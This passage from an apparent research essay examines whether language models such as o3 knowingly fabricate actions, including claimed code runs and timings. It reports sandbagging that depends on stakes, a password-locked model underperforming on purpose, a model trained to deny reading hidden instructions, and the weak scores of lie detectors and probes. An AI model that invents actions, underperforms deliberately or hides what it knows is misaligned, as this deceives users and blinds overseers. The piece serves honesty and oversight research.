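The author also objected more generally that, with enough changes to a prompt, an investigator can nearly always make bad behaviour disappear and then blame it on confusion. Models also reason their way to the conclusion that the user wanted the bad behaviour, so reasoning that sounds confused may be an excuse. This seriously weakens any attempt to clear o3 of lying about its laptop by showing that a clearer prompt stops the behaviour.

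The most convincing evidence of purpose was that o3's accuracy depended on what it stood to lose. Researchers could vary the stakes in the same way to study fabricated actions, for instance by telling a model in half the conversations that the user will reject any timing it hasn't measured. A model that invents measurements to get its answers accepted should invent more of them in that half. Imitation could also cause an increase, though, because a demand for measured timings makes the conversation look more like one in which somebody has measured something.

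### Looking for the lie inside the network

Chains of thought and prompt changes give only indirect evidence of what a model knew. Ideally, researchers would examine the network's internal activity while it writes the claim. The work on Claude's addition showed that a model's account of its method can differ from what the network did, but it did not show whether the network registered the difference.

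*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting when models make statements they believe to be false. In one of its five sets of tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the question seems innocent, but incorrectly when the user intends harm. The model evidently has the knowledge, so its wrong answer isn't due to ignorance.

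None of the five is about fabricated actions. The closest involves a version of Claude that researchers trained to follow encrypted instructions. The model can obey new encrypted instructions, so it must be able to read them, but when asked, it denies being aware of any. Like o3's claims, this denial is a false statement about the model itself, but the researchers trained Claude to make it.

Each lie detector's score is the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. Simply asking the model to judge its own statements scored 0.82 on average. The best method, which trained the model to be more honest before asking it, scored 0.88.

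Methods that read internal activity did worse than simpler approaches. The researchers tested variants of probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones by the activity they produce in the network. So researchers can't yet tell from internal activity whether a model knew that a particular claim was false.

Detectors that read only transcripts also have trouble with claims about completed work, which are more like o3's claims. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* reports that no arrangement of language-model judges had exceeded 0.65 on the same scale at detecting agents that falsely claimed success. Those judges were looking for false reports, whether or not the agent believed them.

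One of Anthropic's tests also shows that a model may confess to an error it didn't make. The researchers trained Claude to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password, then had it continue conversations in which it had given a solution. Claude confessed to an error in 77% of cases where the solution was wrong, but also in 40% of cases where it was correct. At those rates, a confession would raise the probability that a solution was wrong from 50% to only about 66%. So o3's sudden admission that it had no Python tool is weak evidence that it had known all along.

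A probe for fabricated actions would need matched examples. Researchers could compare the network's activity on the sentence "I ran it, and it took 1.8 seconds" in conversations where a tool had returned that figure and in others where nothing had run. A difference wouldn't be enough to show that the model knows the claim is false, because it might only reflect the presence of a tool call in one conversation. The probe would also have to recognise other kinds of false claims, such as an invented phone call.

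### The dispute over the word "lying"

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues would call a false statement a lie even if the model had no intent to deceive and was "confused" when it wrote the statement, as long as it would identify it as false in most other contexts. By that definition, o3's claim about its laptop is probably a lie. Commenters on *o3 Is a Lying Liar* disagreed about whether this definition is sensible.

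One of them said the models clearly knew their answers weren't what people wanted and gave them anyway. Another replied that knowledge a model shows when asked may be inactive while it writes. A model might write a young child's thoughts in language far too sophisticated for a child, yet correctly identify the problem when asked. It might describe the right method for a type of puzzle but use trial and error when given one to solve. On this view, o3 knew in principle that it had no laptop but didn't use that knowledge when it wrote the sentence.

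This commenter added that finding out whether the knowledge was active requires tools for examining the network. The experiment with failed tools gives the idea some support, since asking for a status line brought out knowledge that the model often hadn't used. But o1-preview's remark about web addresses shows that the knowledge is sometimes active, because the model had just written it down.

The opposing commenter saw no benefit in avoiding the word. In some cases, summaries of a model's reasoning show that it has a reason to lie and plans to, and it then lies. The commenter argued that whatever people call this, a model that plans to deceive and then does so "is the threat model", the danger that safety researchers are trying to prevent.

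The first commenter agreed about the danger but thought its cause still mattered. A model might have one overall goal and lie whenever that serves it. Or it might be a patchwork of habits, some honest, some deceptive and some with no aim at all, and the situation determines which habit takes over. The commenter thought the patchwork was much more likely, partly because developers don't train models to have a single goal and partly because people seem to work that way too.

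The two possibilities call for different remedies. If the model has a patchwork of separate habits, a developer can find the situations that set off a bad habit and train a better one, as the status line did with a single instruction, but fixing invented timings may not stop the model from inventing phone calls. If a single goal lies behind both, the model has a reason to switch to another kind of lie when one stops working, and better behaviour in tests may mean only that it has learned what the tests can detect.

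The examples so far look more like a mix of separate tendencies than the result of a single deceptive goal. R1's dishonesty depended heavily on who had written a note, and gemini-2.5-flash told the truth about a timeout but not about a redacted balance. A single goal would have to be strange to produce both patterns. The best evidence of goal-directed behaviour is o3's sandbagging, because the drop in accuracy depended on the consequences for the model, but even that doesn't show that the same goal guides its other answers.

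Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research takes a similar view in Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. He thinks current models mostly try to do well with whatever is grading them, and he doubts that they are plotting to achieve a lasting goal. But he warns that a model with such a goal could behave exactly like one that is only exploiting a test, and that telling the two apart will become the central problem as developers train models on much longer tasks.
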